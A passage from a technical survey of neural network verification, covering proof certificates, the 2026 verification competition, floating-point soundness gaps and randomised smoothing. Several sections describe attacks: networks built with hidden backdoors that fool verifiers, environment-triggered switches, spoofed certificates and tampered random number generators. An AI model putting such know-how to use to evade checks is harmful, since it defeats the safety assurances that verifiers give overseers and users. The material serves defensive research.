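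In a neural network, the variables are real numbers and the constraints are mostly linear equations and inequalities. For these, a list of multipliers can serve as a refutation. Suppose someone claims that no x and y satisfy both

2x − y ≥ 3

−4x + 2y ≥ −5.

Adding twice the first line to the second cancels the variables and leaves 0 ≥ 1, which is false. The multipliers (2, 1) are therefore a certificate that the system has no solution. The checker has to confirm that neither multiplier is negative, since a negative multiplier would reverse an inequality, and then do the addition. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of this kind has no solution.

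Isac and colleagues extended this to networks by attaching a Farkas certificate to every case in the verifier's search. The proof is a tree in which each branching point splits on the sign of one unit's input, and each leaf has a list of multipliers showing that no violation is possible there.

For the toy network, a violation of y ≤ 0.4 would need y > 0.4. In the case x ≥ 0, the equations are

y − a + b = 0

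a − x = 0

b − x = 0.

Multiplying them by 1, 1 and −1 and adding the results gives y = 0, which contradicts y > 0.4. (Negative multipliers are allowed for equations.) In the case x ≤ 0, both a and b are 0, so the first equation alone gives the contradiction. The whole certificate consists of one split and two lists of multipliers, (1, 1, −1) and (1, 0, 0).

Real verifiers also make deductions that no linear combination can justify. For example, if the output of a ReLU unit is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. The proof records each such deduction as a lemma, with the multipliers that prove its starting bound and the name of the rule it applies, taken from a fixed list. The checker goes through the tree, confirming that each split covers both signs and checking every lemma and leaf. It doesn't have to search for multipliers or choose which units to split.

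Easy checking does not imply a short proof, since the tree can still grow exponentially with the number of units.

### Marabou's proofs

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, an existing verifier, and tested it on four properties of each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou found that the property held in 113 of the 180 cases. The proofs for these cases had more than 1.46 million leaves, of which 77, spread over 16 proofs, failed the check. A separate solver that uses exact arithmetic then confirmed that all 77 leaves were free of violations, taking less than 20 seconds for each, so the verdicts were right even though some of the proofs were faulty.

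Producing proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average. This figure understates the slowdown, because the researchers had to turn off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs. The proofs also don't cover the preprocessing Marabou does before its search. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) confirms that proof production still worked with only some of the tool's features. *PICID* (2025) describes a version that tests each list of multipliers before adding it to the proof and passes any case with a faulty list to other solvers. This version writes its proofs in Alethe, a proof format for general-purpose logic solvers.

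The original checker was a C++ program whose arithmetic was subject to rounding errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement called Imarabou, which uses exact arithmetic. It is written in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. Its developers proved in Imandra that if the multipliers at a leaf pass the check, the linear constraints there have no solution. They also proved some facts about the splits and lemmas, but left a correctness proof of the whole checker to future work. Imarabou is more reliable than the C++ checker but scales less well.

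The other obstacle is the size of the proofs. Marabou records each lemma as soon as it finds it, although many turn out to be irrelevant. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) work backwards from each leaf and keep only the lemmas that its contradiction uses. They can often drop some of these too. For example, if a contradiction requires a combination to be negative and its value is −2, the contradiction still holds if removing a lemma raises that value only to −1.

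Across six benchmarks, the best minimisation method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. On ACAS Xu, the average proof shrank from about 302,000 lists of multipliers to 53,000. Without minimisation, Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu problems. Removing only the unused lemmas prevented all of these memory failures, although 29 problems then reached the five-hour time limit.

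The largest network in these experiments classifies handwritten digits and has 1,750 ReLU units and about 575,000 parameters. Checking a proof about it took 27 minutes on average, longer than the 21 minutes Marabou took to find and record the proof. Minimisation cut the checking time to between four and eight minutes, depending on the variant. The experiments included every benchmark from the field's annual competition on which proof-producing Marabou scaled reasonably, so this network's size was roughly the limit of the method in 2025.

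Verifiers can handle larger networks by *abstraction*, which means replacing the network with a smaller one. They merge units that have similar ranges, then widen the next layer's possible values to cover any error from merging. If the smaller network cannot produce a forbidden output, neither can the original. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a certificate with two parts, a proof that the smaller network cannot produce a forbidden output and a proof that its outputs cover those of the original. They expected much shorter proofs but had not yet measured them.

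### Proving the verifier's rules once

Proving the verifier sound once is the alternative to producing a certificate for each verdict. Mature verifiers are too large and complicated for a proof of the whole program to be practical, but the mathematical rules inside them are compact. DeepPoly's rule for ReLU, for example, takes only a few lines to state and gives linear upper and lower bounds on the output of a unit whose input lies between l and u.

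Singh and colleagues built ProveSound, a tool that automatically checks such rules, which developers write in a small special-purpose language. For each rule, ProveSound must show that the bounds always contain the unit's true value, whatever network the unit belongs to. Since no one can list all possible networks, it represents the relevant part of an arbitrary network with symbols and passes the resulting formula to an automatic solver. If the solver proves the formula, the rule is sound for networks of any depth.

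Proving a method's rules sound doesn't slow down each verification, and it can catch a mistake in a new method before anyone uses it. But the proof covers the mathematics, not the code that implements it. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN run on graphics processors and use rounded arithmetic, and a programming error could still produce a wrong verdict from sound rules. A Farkas certificate would expose that error, because its checker doesn't depend on the verifier's code.

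### Networks inside larger programs

A proof about a network is often only one step in a proof about a car or an aircraft. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) extends proof-carrying code to programs that contain neural networks, and divides the proof into three parts. The first shows that the network's numerical inputs and outputs satisfy some property. The second translates this into a property of the quantities that the numbers represent, and the third shows that this property makes the whole program safe.

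In one example, a car follows another car travelling at constant speed. Let p be the distance between them, v the speed at which the rear car is closing in, and B a fixed rate of braking. Braking at rate B, the rear car closes the gap by v²/2B before it stops gaining on the front car. The network has to satisfy "if p > v²/2B, then brake at a rate of at least B". A neural network verifier can check this condition after rescaling it to match the network, whose inputs and outputs all lie between −1 and 1. A theorem prover that can handle differential equations then uses the condition to prove that p always stays above zero.

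The conversion is easy to get wrong, because the verifier works with scaled numbers and the theorem prover with metres and seconds. Vehicle, a specification language, lets the programmer state the property once and translates it for both tools. As of 2025 it supported one verifier, Marabou, and one theorem prover, Agda. Without a certificate from the verifier, the theorem prover has to accept the first part of the proof unchecked, so the whole safety argument depends on the verifier having no relevant bug.

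### The 2026 competition

Most leading verifiers still compete without producing proofs. Thirteen tools took part in the field's annual contest in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2025 edition ranked seven tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

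A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether "holds" or "violated", loses 150 for an incorrect one, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so if two tools disagree, the one that answered "violated" has to supply an input that breaks the property. If a check confirms that the input breaks it, "holds" was wrong. Otherwise, "violated" counts as wrong.

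These rules make good use of the evidence available, but they catch a false "holds" only when another tool finds a counterexample. If no tool finds one, every tool that answered "holds" earns 10 points. A tool can therefore gain points by answering "holds" without a proof, provided it is right more than 15 times out of 16. One entrant, SobolBox, samples many inputs, searches for the extreme outputs and answers "holds" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave 204 of them in the competition's main track, and the organisers counted only two incorrect results for it overall.

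Two of the benchmarks address this weakness. SAT ReLU contains 100 networks, each encoding a random logical formula so that the property fails exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, and the designer knows which. In SoundnessBench, the designers hid counterexamples in some of the problems, where standard search methods are unlikely to find them. A wrong answer of "holds" can then be detected even if the other tools also miss the counterexample. For future competitions, the organisers plan to explore scoring such problems by their known answers.

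In the main track, eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample, 1,135 in total. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 of these, which its developer blamed on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and nnenum had 58. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one and solved 3,164 problems. The total includes both false verdicts and badly reported counterexamples, so it doesn't measure how often "holds" is wrong, but it does show that errors are common enough for certificates to be worth having.

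Second place went to vibecheck, a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It scored 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. It returned "holds" 1,947 times. The evidence for those results is that no other tool produced a valid counterexample, which is weak evidence for problems that few tools can solve. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs for "holds" results as a longer-term goal of the competition.

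### What verification costs

One of the 2026 benchmarks comes from an attempt to verify six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen had trained to be provably robust. The classifiers sort small colour images into ten classes for CIFAR-10 and 200 for TinyImageNet. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image to verify each network on 10,000 test images.

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
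|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks. It ran for 1,000 seconds on each of these, or almost 35 days in total.

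The timeouts also make the networks hard to compare. In the first two rows, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier left 14.33% of its images undecided. Its true robust accuracy is therefore between 60.28% and 74.61%, while the standard network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%. The wide network may well be more robust but harder to verify.

Robustness also reduces ordinary accuracy. Classifiers trained only for accuracy get more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images right, while the networks trained for ε = 8/255 get about 57%.

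### The distance to frontier models

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of its tasks allow changes to only a few pixels, which makes them much easier than expected for a network of this size. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

The competition's benchmark for transformer image classifiers uses two models with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, far fewer than large language models, which are also transformers. Their designers reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible, and the models classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. In the language benchmark, the verifier examines a network of about 4,000 parameters that sorts sentences into two classes. A much larger language model first turns each sentence into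 a list of numbers, but the proof doesn't cover that model.

The leading AI companies mostly do not publish the sizes of their models. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in 2025, has about a trillion. Kimi K2 therefore has roughly 7,000 times as many parameters as VGG16, 13 million times as many as the larger transformer in the competition, and 1.7 million times as many as the digit classifier for which Marabou produced checkable proofs. Faster hardware alone is unlikely to close these gaps, because the number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the number of units.

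## Verified networks that behave differently when deployed

Even a correct proof about a network may not apply to the network as it runs. α,β-CROWN, Marabou and most other verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, where every sum and product is exact. A deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every operation, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the software library and the chip.

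### Why the order of addition matters

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits. The double-precision format has 53 binary digits, enough to represent every whole number up to 2^53, which is 9,007,199,254,740,992. Just beyond that point it can represent only even numbers, so 2^53 + 1 lies exactly halfway between two neighbours, 2^53 and 2^53 + 2. The default rounding mode is round-to-nearest, ties-to-even, which sends a tie to the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0. Here that is 2^53. The value of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 therefore depends on which operation comes first:

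(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 2^53 − 2^53 = 0

(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1.

If the computer always rounded upwards, the first line would give 2.

Every unit in a network computes a sum, often with hundreds or thousands of terms. The rounding error is usually tiny compared with the result, but it can be relatively large when big numbers cancel and leave a small difference. If later layers depend on that difference, rounding can decide the network's answer. For example, in the 32-bit format that most machine-learning software uses by default, adding 1 to 2^24 (about 16.8 million) and then subtracting 2^24 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding.

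### Errors in the verifier's own arithmetic

Verifiers also run on computers, so their own arithmetic can go wrong. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) exploits this in MIPVerify, a verifier that in theory settles every question about a ReLU network. MIPVerify translates the question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver, which does floating-point arithmetic in its own order. The researchers designed a small network whose output class depends on a cancellation like the one above. When the network runs, it adds the numbers in an order that gives the right result, but the solver loses the small term. MIPVerify missed the violation in all 8,500 parameter settings they tried with each of three solvers.

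They then built this network into a classifier of handwritten digits as a hidden switch. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier's answer moves up by one digit. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, MIPVerify reported errors for 4.38% of the test images, the same as for the original classifier. The correct figure was 100%, because brightening that one pixel makes any correct answer wrong.

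As a defence, Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by a tiny amount, such as one part in a billion. This left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11%. In about half of all cases, the change permanently disables the switch. In one case where the switch still worked, MIPVerify could now find the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images. The defence works against this attack, but the researchers expect that other attacks are possible.

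MIPVerify's verdict was false even for the idealised network with exact arithmetic, so Farkas certificates checked in exact arithmetic would have helped. They would not help when the idealised network has the property but the deployed one does not.

### Honest networks and chosen inputs

An attacker doesn't always need to tamper with the network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained two small image classifiers to be robust and did not modify them afterwards. From each dataset they took 32 test images for which MIPVerify had proved robustness, with ε = 0.1 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, then searched around the weakest point in the permitted region for an input that the running network classified differently. They repeated this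 for five ways of computing the convolutional layers, all available in PyTorch.

| Implementation | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Some of the other attempts failed only because MIPVerify ran out of time. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, was the easiest to exploit.

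The attack depends on finding images that the verifier can only just prove robust. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the dimmed ones, so its imprecision happened to leave a margin for rounding error. That margin offers no protection if the attacker also chooses the network. Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN's robustness claim was wrong under all five implementations.

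### Theoretical and practical soundness

In 2025, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity separated these failures by distinguishing two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is *practically sound* if its bounds contain whatever the deployed network outputs, in any environment where it might run. MIPVerify lacks even theoretical soundness. Verifiers based on interval arithmetic can achieve theoretical soundness by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

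They argue that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. Theoretically sound verifiers guarantee properties only of a network's exact output, but a deployed network's output also depends on the precision and order of its operations, which may even vary from one run to the next. For suitable weights, the gap between the exact and the deployed output can be large enough to change the predicted class. They assume that the attacker supplies the network and knows enough about the deployment environment to make the network behave differently there. A verifier can therefore correctly prove a property of the exact network while the deployed one violates it.

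The sum from the start of this section illustrates the first three premises. An interval verifier that computes (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 gets the range [1, 1], which is correct for exact arithmetic. A device that adds the 1 first outputs 0, which is outside that range. With the device's order, the verifier would get [0, 2], which contains both results, but it normally has no information about that order.

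Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity tested the argument by building networks with backdoors, and every verifier they tried was vulnerable. Summarizing this attack in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) stresses that the trigger is a feature of the environment, such as summation order or precision, rather than anything in the input. A consumer who tests the network on a different machine may therefore see nothing wrong.

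The first three premises are facts about arithmetic, so the strength of the argument depends on how realistic the attacker is. A company that trains and deploys its own network faces no such attacker, but someone who downloads a stranger's network, or an authority that approves networks for others to use, may well face one. Proof-carrying code was designed for this situation, but its consumers checked a proof about the same code they were about to run.

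### What remains for an honest producer

Murray measured how much rounding matters in untampered networks. The experiments used Tobler and colleagues' certifier, which works in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so errors in its own arithmetic were not a concern. The certifier uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin between the top score and a rival score by at most L × d. If the margin at x exceeds L × ε for every rival class, the network gives the same answer for every input within ε of x.

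Murray found false certificates for three ordinarily trained classifiers running in 32-bit floating point, but only for values of ε between roughly 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. The usual values for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3. At those values, a search among ordinary 8-bit images refuted none of the certificates for the test images. The search was incomplete, so it doesn't rule out false ones.

The result changed when Murray altered the weights so that large intermediate values cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual distance, but the search showed that at least 24 of these certificates were false. For similarly altered classifiers of clothing and CIFAR-10 images, the search refuted 204 and 370 certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued.

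An honest producer who runs a network in 32-bit arithmetic can thus expect a real-number proof to predict the network's behaviour well, especially if the proof has some slack. But the certifier cannot distinguish an honest network from an altered one, so an outside consumer still has to trust the producer, which a certificate should make unnecessary.

Lower precision also leaves an honest producer in a weaker position. When the same three classifiers ran in 16-bit arithmetic, the false certificates appeared at distances from about 0.0004 to 0.009, thousands of times larger than before. Specialised AI chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit formats because these formats are faster.

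### Verifying the floating-point program

The most direct response is to verify the program that will run, including every rounding step. This can reveal problems that don't appear in exact arithmetic. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic, but Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that its 32-bit version can decrease. At x = 15 it gives 0.9375, but at about 15.0000029 the denominator rounds up enough that the result falls to about 0.9374999.

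Current tools can barely verify neural network code. Manino and colleagues gave eight general-purpose software verifiers 912 problems about neural network code in C, with known answers and 15 minutes of processor time for each problem. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest. They solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. The largest network had only 170,000 parameters. CBMC gave the most correct answers, with 371 right and 121 wrong, while ESBMC had 162 right and none wrong.

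It takes far less computation to prove a limit on the total rounding error than to follow each rounding step. Murray does this by requiring a larger margin. Let m be the margin that the deployed network computes at x, E₁ a bound on the rounding error in that margin, and E₂ a bound on the error at any other input within ε. The certifier accepts x only if, for every rival class,

m − E₁ − Lε − E₂ > 0.

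Subtracting E₁ gives a lower bound on the exact margin at x. Subtracting Lε accounts for the move to another input, and subtracting E₂ accounts for rounding at that input. The bounds hold for any order of summation, so the consumer doesn't have to know which order the device uses. The check also requires proof that no number overflows the format.

With this check, the certifier rejected all the known false certificates and certified nothing at the usual distances for the altered networks. On five of the six unaltered networks, the share of test inputs it certified fell by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points. On the sixth, for CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, though comparing the network's run with a double-precision one tightened the bounds enough to raise it to 33.0%. Each input took a few milliseconds on a laptop.

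Murray also tested ERAN, an older verifier that accounts for rounding. On CIFAR-10, its share of images both correctly classified and certified fell from 41.3% to 3.0%, even in a configuration that undercounted the rounding. The newer method covers only simple fully connected networks so far, certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, and does not model the fused operations and special hardware that many deployments use. Its theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it does not.

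### Fixing the order, or using integers

Producers could instead specify the order of every operation and require consumers to follow it. The proof would then apply to a definite computation, but the verifier would still have to account for rounding in that order. Zombori and colleagues conjecture that an attacker could exploit any fixed order. The consumer would also have to give up libraries that rearrange sums for speed, and a proof for one implementation would not apply to another. If the order is left free, the verifier must cover every order the hardware might choose, and the number of orders can grow exponentially with the length of the sum.

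Integer arithmetic removes the problem because integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided that the numbers stay within range, so the verifier and the device can agree exactly. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed step sizes, coarse enough for rounding to remove any error. *Binarised* networks are the most restricted, with only two possible values for each weight and activation, and verifiers can be both sound and complete for them. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, describes a bit-precise method for networks on processors that have only integer arithmetic.

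To use integer arithmetic, the producer has to convert or retrain the network, and coarse values can reduce its accuracy. A proof about the original network doesn't carry over to the integer version. An exact description of the integer network is also of little use if the verifier relies on a solver that makes rounding errors. Integers are probably the cleanest choice for a new system that has to be verifiable, but they don't help with the many floating-point networks already in use.

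### Tolerances in the 2026 competition

The annual verification competition has to judge conflicting results from tools that calculate slightly differently. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it met the specification's constraints within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changed the problem the tools were solving. Suppose a specification requires an output of at most 0.5, and the largest possible output is 0.49995. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, an input that gives 0.49995 would count as a violation. Two tools could then give opposite answers that are both correct under the rules.

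In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on the input. They ran each proposed counterexample through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output broke the property exactly, the counterexample was correct and could be used against tools that had answered "holds". If the output broke the property only with an allowance of 10^−4, the tool that proposed the counterexample still received full points, but the result did not count against those tools.

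Ladner and colleagues call this rule a "compromise". It stops tolerances from turning a true property into a false one, without penalising tools for small numerical differences. But the reference program also computes in floating point, so its output can differ from the exact output that many verifiers reason about. A tool with a valid proof about real numbers could in principle lose points because rounding pushed the reference output across the boundary. Fixing the software version makes such decisions reproducible, but they still depend on the implementation. They could also vary with the processor, since the organisers ran the check on the type of machine each team had chosen.

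## Randomised smoothing and statistical certificates

Verifiers that follow a network's arithmetic can only handle networks up to a certain size. Randomised smoothing avoids this limit by treating the network as a black box. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on every noisy copy and counts the answers. The resulting certificate holds only with a stated confidence, and it applies to the majority vote rather than to the network itself.

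Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues had already proved a weaker guarantee for this method when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact one. Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give when we add to each coordinate of the input an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose that, for noisy copies of x, f returns class A with probability at least p, where p is more than 1/2. Then g returns A for every input closer to x than

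R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all coordinates.

### Why the theorem holds

If an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. When the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Since f outputs A on most of the old cloud, it must also output A on much of the new one.

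We can find the smallest share of the new cloud that A could have by constructing the worst possible f. This f must return A on a share p of the old cloud, chosen to contain as little as possible of the new one. It therefore returns something other than A at the points most over-represented in the new cloud, which are those furthest in the direction of δ. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, the worst f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the near side.

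Only the displacement along δ now matters, and this is a normal variable with standard deviation σ. The boundary must be at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x for A to have a share p of the old cloud. The centre of the new cloud is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, the length of δ, so A's share there is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is more than 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The proof assumes nothing about f, so the method works for networks of any size and design. The radius is also the largest that can be proved from p alone, because the worst f is an actual classifier with the same p.

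### From counts to a radius

Nobody can compute the probability exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often f returns that class. From this count they calculate p, a lower confidence bound that exceeds the true probability in at most 0.1% of runs. If p is not above 1/2, the procedure abstains.

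Suppose σ = 0.5 and about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the same class. The lower bound is then about 0.99, and since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16. At distance 1, the top class's share of the votes could fall as low as Φ(2.326 − 2), or 63%, but it would still win.

The radius has a ceiling even if all the copies agree. If the true probability is q, then n copies all agree with probability qⁿ. The lower bound is the q for which this equals 0.001, so

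p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, and R ≈ 3.81σ.

Raising the maximum certifiable radius to 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, and raising it to 5σ takes about 24 million. A larger σ also raises the maximum, but more noise makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes.

### What the certificate covers

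The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The underlying network may change its answer when a single pixel changes, so anyone who runs it once without noise to save time has no guarantee. A deployed system estimates the smoothed classifier's answer by a vote over noisy copies of the input, usually far fewer than were used for the certificate. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains if the vote is too close, and they point out that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make it abstain often.

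The certificate also applies to only one input and one measure of distance. A radius of 1 covers a change of all 255 steps to one colour value, or of about 8 steps to each of 1,000 values. But raising every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by one step, which nobody would notice, moves the image a distance of 1.52, outside the radius. A slight rotation can move it much further.

The 0.1% is the chance that a sampling run produces a false certificate, and it applies to each input separately. Among 10,000 certified images, up to ten certificates could be false on average, with no indication of which ones.

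### Spoofed certificates

A certified label can be wrong. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploited this by altering images so that they got a wrong label and a large certified radius. In one example, the network labelled a black swan as a "hook". The changes are large in Euclidean distance but hard to see, because they mostly lighten or darken smooth areas without shifting the colours. The researchers adjusted each change until the network also gave noisy copies of the image the same wrong label.

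| Images | σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, someone who trusted only images with large certified radii would have favoured the attacker's images. On ImageNet, the attack was weaker at the two higher noise levels, perhaps partly because the researchers tried only ten wrong classes per image.

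Each of these certificates correctly implies that images close to the doctored one get the same label. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CROWN-IBP, which issues deterministic certificates, so the problem is not specific to smoothing. *Certified but fooled breaking certified defenses with ghost certificates* (2026) continues this line of attack.

Publishing the radius can also help an attacker, who then knows that searching inside it is pointless. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information and finds the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks.

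### What a third party can check

With a Farkas certificate, the consumer can recheck every step of the proof. A smoothing certificate is based on a count of the noisy samples that the network assigned to the predicted class, such as 99,100 out of 100,000. The consumer can recalculate the radius from the count, but the count is no evidence that anyone ran the network. To check the count, the consumer has to repeat the sampling, which takes as much computation as the producer used and makes the producer's certificate redundant.

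The producer could publish the seed, the number from which a pseudorandom generator computes all its output, so that the consumer can spot-check a few samples. But the producer must not choose the seed. If each seed has a 0.1% chance of giving a false certificate, a producer who tries 1,000 seeds has a 63% chance of finding one that does. A producer who knows the noise before training could even fit the network to those samples. The seed should therefore come from the consumer or a public lottery, after the producer has committed to a network. A cryptographic proof that the producer ran the network as claimed could replace the rerun, but the seed would still need to be chosen this way.

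Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that the theorem also requires each answer to be independent of earlier inputs and answers. A consumer who can only query the producer's server cannot confirm this. A program that returns one class for its first million calls and another afterwards would get a false certificate.

Refuting a smoothing certificate also takes statistical evidence. The challenger has to show with high confidence that the majority class is different at a second point the certificate covers, whereas a single run of the network on a counterexample refutes a deterministic certificate. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce an attack on smoothing from *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022). They suspect that it relied on majority votes without a confidence test and tried many candidates, some of which would have seemed to succeed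 by luck. Their objection doesn't affect that paper's attacks on linear classifiers and a neural network verifier.

### Tampering with the noise

The source of randomness is part of the trusted base. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tampered with PCG64, NumPy's default random number generator. PCG64 produces 64-bit integers, which NumPy converts into normally distributed numbers. One bit determines the sign of the result, and eight others select the part of the bell curve it comes from.

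In one attack, the researchers forced the sign bit so that the noise was never negative. They tested it on 500 CIFAR-10 images and compared radii wherever the predicted class stayed the same. The certified radius grew by a factor of at least 1.5 for 28% of these images, and by a factor of 81 for one. A second attack altered the selection bits so that more of the noise was close to zero, where the network more often gives its usual answer.

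The factor of 81 comes from the crudest version, which standard tests easily detect given enough output. The subtlest version of the second attack changed only some of the numbers. It raised the radius by a factor of 1.5 or more for 7% of images, and by a factor of six at most. It passed a common test of whether 5,000 samples are normally distributed. Three tests from the US standards agency NIST caught it, but only on streams of more than 100,000 bits, whereas NIST's recommended minimum for those tests is 100 bits.

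Dahiya and colleagues want new standards that test the distribution a program actually uses, with several tests and about 100,000 samples. They acknowledge that such testing is too slow to run continuously and that no single test caught every attack. A consumer can avoid a dishonest producer's generator by using another, but many consumers rely on a cloud provider for both hardware and software.

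### Rounding errors in the noise

A trustworthy random number generator does not guarantee a correct certificate, because adding noise involves rounding. Voráček and Hein demonstrate this with a classifier that takes a single number x and outputs 1 if (x − a) + a equals x in floating-point arithmetic, and 0 otherwise, where a = 210/255. In exact arithmetic, the output would always be 1. In floating point, it is 1 for practically every x made by adding noise to a, but for only 46% of those made by adding noise to 0. The outputs differ because the rounding in the last digits of x depends on the number to which the noise was added.

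With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around a, and a simpler confidence bound gives 1.26. But the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away. The theorem's proof relies on the clouds around similar images overlapping, and rounding can leave them almost disjoint.

Voráček and Hein applied this test to all 3,072 values in an image to build a classifier that recognises noisy copies of known test images. They sorted the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and certified the correct group for all 1,000 test images at radius 3. Yet for each of those images, some change of length 1 or less produces the wrong answer. A dishonest company could combine this classifier with an ordinary network to get excellent certificates on a leaked test set and normal behaviour on everything else.

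They fix this by rounding each noisy image to a coarse grid before the network receives it, which erases the traces. They also draw the rounded values directly, using random integers and a high-precision table, because the usual programs for generating normal noise make rounding errors too. The method then assumes only that the random source supplies fair coin flips, which a tampered generator would still violate. With this fix, the example above gets a correct radius of 0.6.

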